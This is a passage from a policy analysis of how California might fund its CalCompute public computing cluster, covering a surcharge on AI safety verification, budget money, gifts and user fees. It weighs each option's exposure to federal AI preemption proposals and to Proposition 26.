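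California could argue that testing helps deployment because people are more willing to use products they trust. GovOps Secretary Nick Maduros made a version of this argument in the governor's press release, calling safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin". The argument may be sound as policy, but a court would be unlikely to accept it, because almost every safety rule would then count as facilitating AI, including the rules that the House moratorium was meant to stop.

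Romo would be a better witness for the state. He told StateScoop that he supports GovOps's recommendations, but that his group wants communities to have more control over AI and more access to it, and safety oversight is "such a small aspect" of that. If lawmakers built the cluster Romo describes and let safety researchers use it, its purpose would be much easier to defend than that of the GovOps version alone.

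Losing the exception might not matter. Finding a flaw in a model does not legally restrict the company that made it, so a testing cluster would probably still be outside a ban on laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. But a shutdown order based on tests at CalCompute would regulate the developer, and a federal ban could block the order without closing the cluster.

California could make the testing program more useful by requiring developers to give the cluster copies of their closed models, but the line would then be harder to defend. That would be a substantive requirement on AI under the House text. If the state demanded the copies before release, it might also fall within the June 2026 House draft's ban on regulating AI development.

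The December 2025 executive order is more favorable to the cluster. Its compute carve-out covers laws *relating to* "AI compute and data center infrastructure", whatever their purpose, and testing models takes the same kind of machine as training them. The surcharge fits less well. It relates to computers in that it raises money for them, but a charge on safety verification relates more naturally to oversight. The carve-out also doesn't bind the Commerce Department, which would have more reason to put California on its list of states with onerous laws if the Legislature passed the cluster in one package with mandatory verification and shutdown powers.

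The Supreme Court's distinction between owners and regulators also applies differently to the cluster and the surcharge. California would act as an owner when it ran the cluster, but it would be neither buyer nor seller when a developer hired a verification organization. The owner of a private cluster could ask AI companies to contribute to its costs, but only a government could require them to.

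### A 5 percent surcharge on a $2 million fee

StateScoop's account of the GovOps report gives no rate for the surcharge, so the rate and fee in this example are invented. If the rate were 5 percent and a developer paid a verification organization $2 million, the developer would owe California another $100,000. For a large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that would be less than 0.02 percent of revenue.

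The surcharge's small size would help it under the White House's March 2026 recommendation, which objects to state laws that impose "undue burdens", but not under the House moratorium, which had no exception for small amounts. Collecting the surcharge from an unwilling company would be enforcement in the ordinary sense, unlike sending a report to the Legislature. The moratorium's exception also did not cover taxes and fees aimed specifically at AI, and the surcharge would apply only to AI developers.

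California might fairly reply that the surcharge, by its wording, falls on a service contract and not on an AI model. But a court could easily decide that a charge on examining AI is a charge on AI, because the developer would owe the money only if somebody had examined its model. The state would be in a somewhat better position if it charged the verification organizations and let them decide whether to raise their prices, though the developers would probably end up paying.

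The surcharge would therefore probably fail the House test whether or not it was based on cost. The cost basis would matter more under the Senate's text of June 29, 2025, which exempted a law that mainly helped AI from the condition on requirements but not from the condition on fees. A law combining a general research cluster with the surcharge might have reached the fee condition, and California would then have had to explain what cost the $100,000 was based on.

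Under the GovOps plan, the developer's money would pay for computers that other people use. Charging the developer for GovOps to certify the verification organization and check its work would be easy to justify, because the developer's own verification would create that cost. California could argue that independent testing is a cost of releasing a powerful model, much as inspection is a cost of running a restaurant. This is the best argument available, but it covers only the testing, not a startup's training run or a student's climate model on the same machines.

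A percentage charge also depends on the verifier's price rather than the cost of testing the model. If a second developer with a very similar model found a verifier that charged $1 million, it would owe $50,000, half as much as the first developer, even though researchers would need the same computing power to test its model. A charge based on cost would divide the state's estimate of testing costs among developers, regardless of what they paid their verifiers.

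California would face a similar question under its own constitution. Since voters approved Proposition 26 in 2010, a state charge counts as a tax unless it fits one of several exceptions, such as a charge for a service to the payer or for the reasonable cost of regulating the payer. The Legislature can raise a tax only with a two-thirds vote in each house. A surcharge that paid for general research computing would probably be a tax, so it could be hard to pass even without a federal ban.

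The surcharge might also raise little money. Four of these $100,000 payments would equal the $400,000 in access that METR's inquiry used, but matching New York's $275 million commitment to Empire AI would take 2,750 of them, from $5.5 billion in verification fees. The state may not certify its first organization until January 2028, so it might collect nothing before then. At a similar rate, the surcharge would be better for funding particular tests than for building a cluster.

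The state would also have to decide whether to require verification. If verification is voluntary, the surcharge will raise its price, and some developers will buy less of it. If the state requires it, the revenue will be steadier but will depend on an auditing rule that the FRONTIER Act could preempt.

### Other ways to pay

The surcharge is the riskiest of the four ways to fund CalCompute in the table. The assessments of federal risk are inferences from the 2025 and 2026 texts.

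| Source of money | Would it bring the CalCompute section into operation? | Risk from federal preemption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General state budget | Yes, if lawmakers appropriate it for that section | Low | Competes with every other state program |
| Private gifts to the University of California | No | Very low | Donors may want influence |
| User fees | No | Low, if rates follow costs | Excludes people who can't pay |
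| Verification surcharge | Yes, if the law also appropriates the proceeds for that section | High | Depends on developers paying for verification |

Money from the general budget is the safest option legally, because the state would be spending its own funds and not charging AI companies, but it is politically difficult to secure. In the April budget agenda, the state's Legislative Analyst recommended ending a $4 million education program, partly to reduce projected deficits, and a computing cluster would cost many times that amount. Lawmakers could begin cheaply by funding only the statutory consortium, whose members serve without pay, but they would also need to move its January 2027 deadline.

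Private gifts raise almost no preemption problem because they are voluntary. SB 53's clause on donations to the University of California is dormant, like the rest of the section, but a university can accept gifts for computers without it. A gift can also speed up a project, as the Simons Foundation's did for Empire AI. A gift from an AI company would be more awkward for a cluster meant to test that company's models, and would recreate the dependence GovOps wants to avoid.

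An owner would ordinarily charge user fees, but the House text would have required those fees to be based on cost. California could have given academics free computing time and charged startups the full cost of theirs. Charging startups more than that to pay for the academics would have been legally risky, because the extra would have been a subsidy rather than a cost of serving the startups. Somebody would also have to pay for the machines before CalCompute could collect any fees.

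California could combine these methods by building the cluster with budget money and gifts, recovering some running costs from startups, and paying for tests of frontier models through a surcharge in a separate law. If a court blocked the surcharge, the testing program would shrink but the cluster would stay open. Separate laws would also make it harder for a challenger to argue that the cluster was part of a scheme to regulate AI.

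Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and Legislature will have to choose. Former state attorney general Xavier Becerra ran to succeed him, and his 2026 campaign's platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, promised "firm guardrails around real harms" and said that AI's gains should reach every community. The first promise is closer to GovOps's idea of CalCompute and the second to the volunteers', but neither commits Becerra to paying for a cluster. The new governor must propose a budget by January 10, nine days after the volunteers' report is due.
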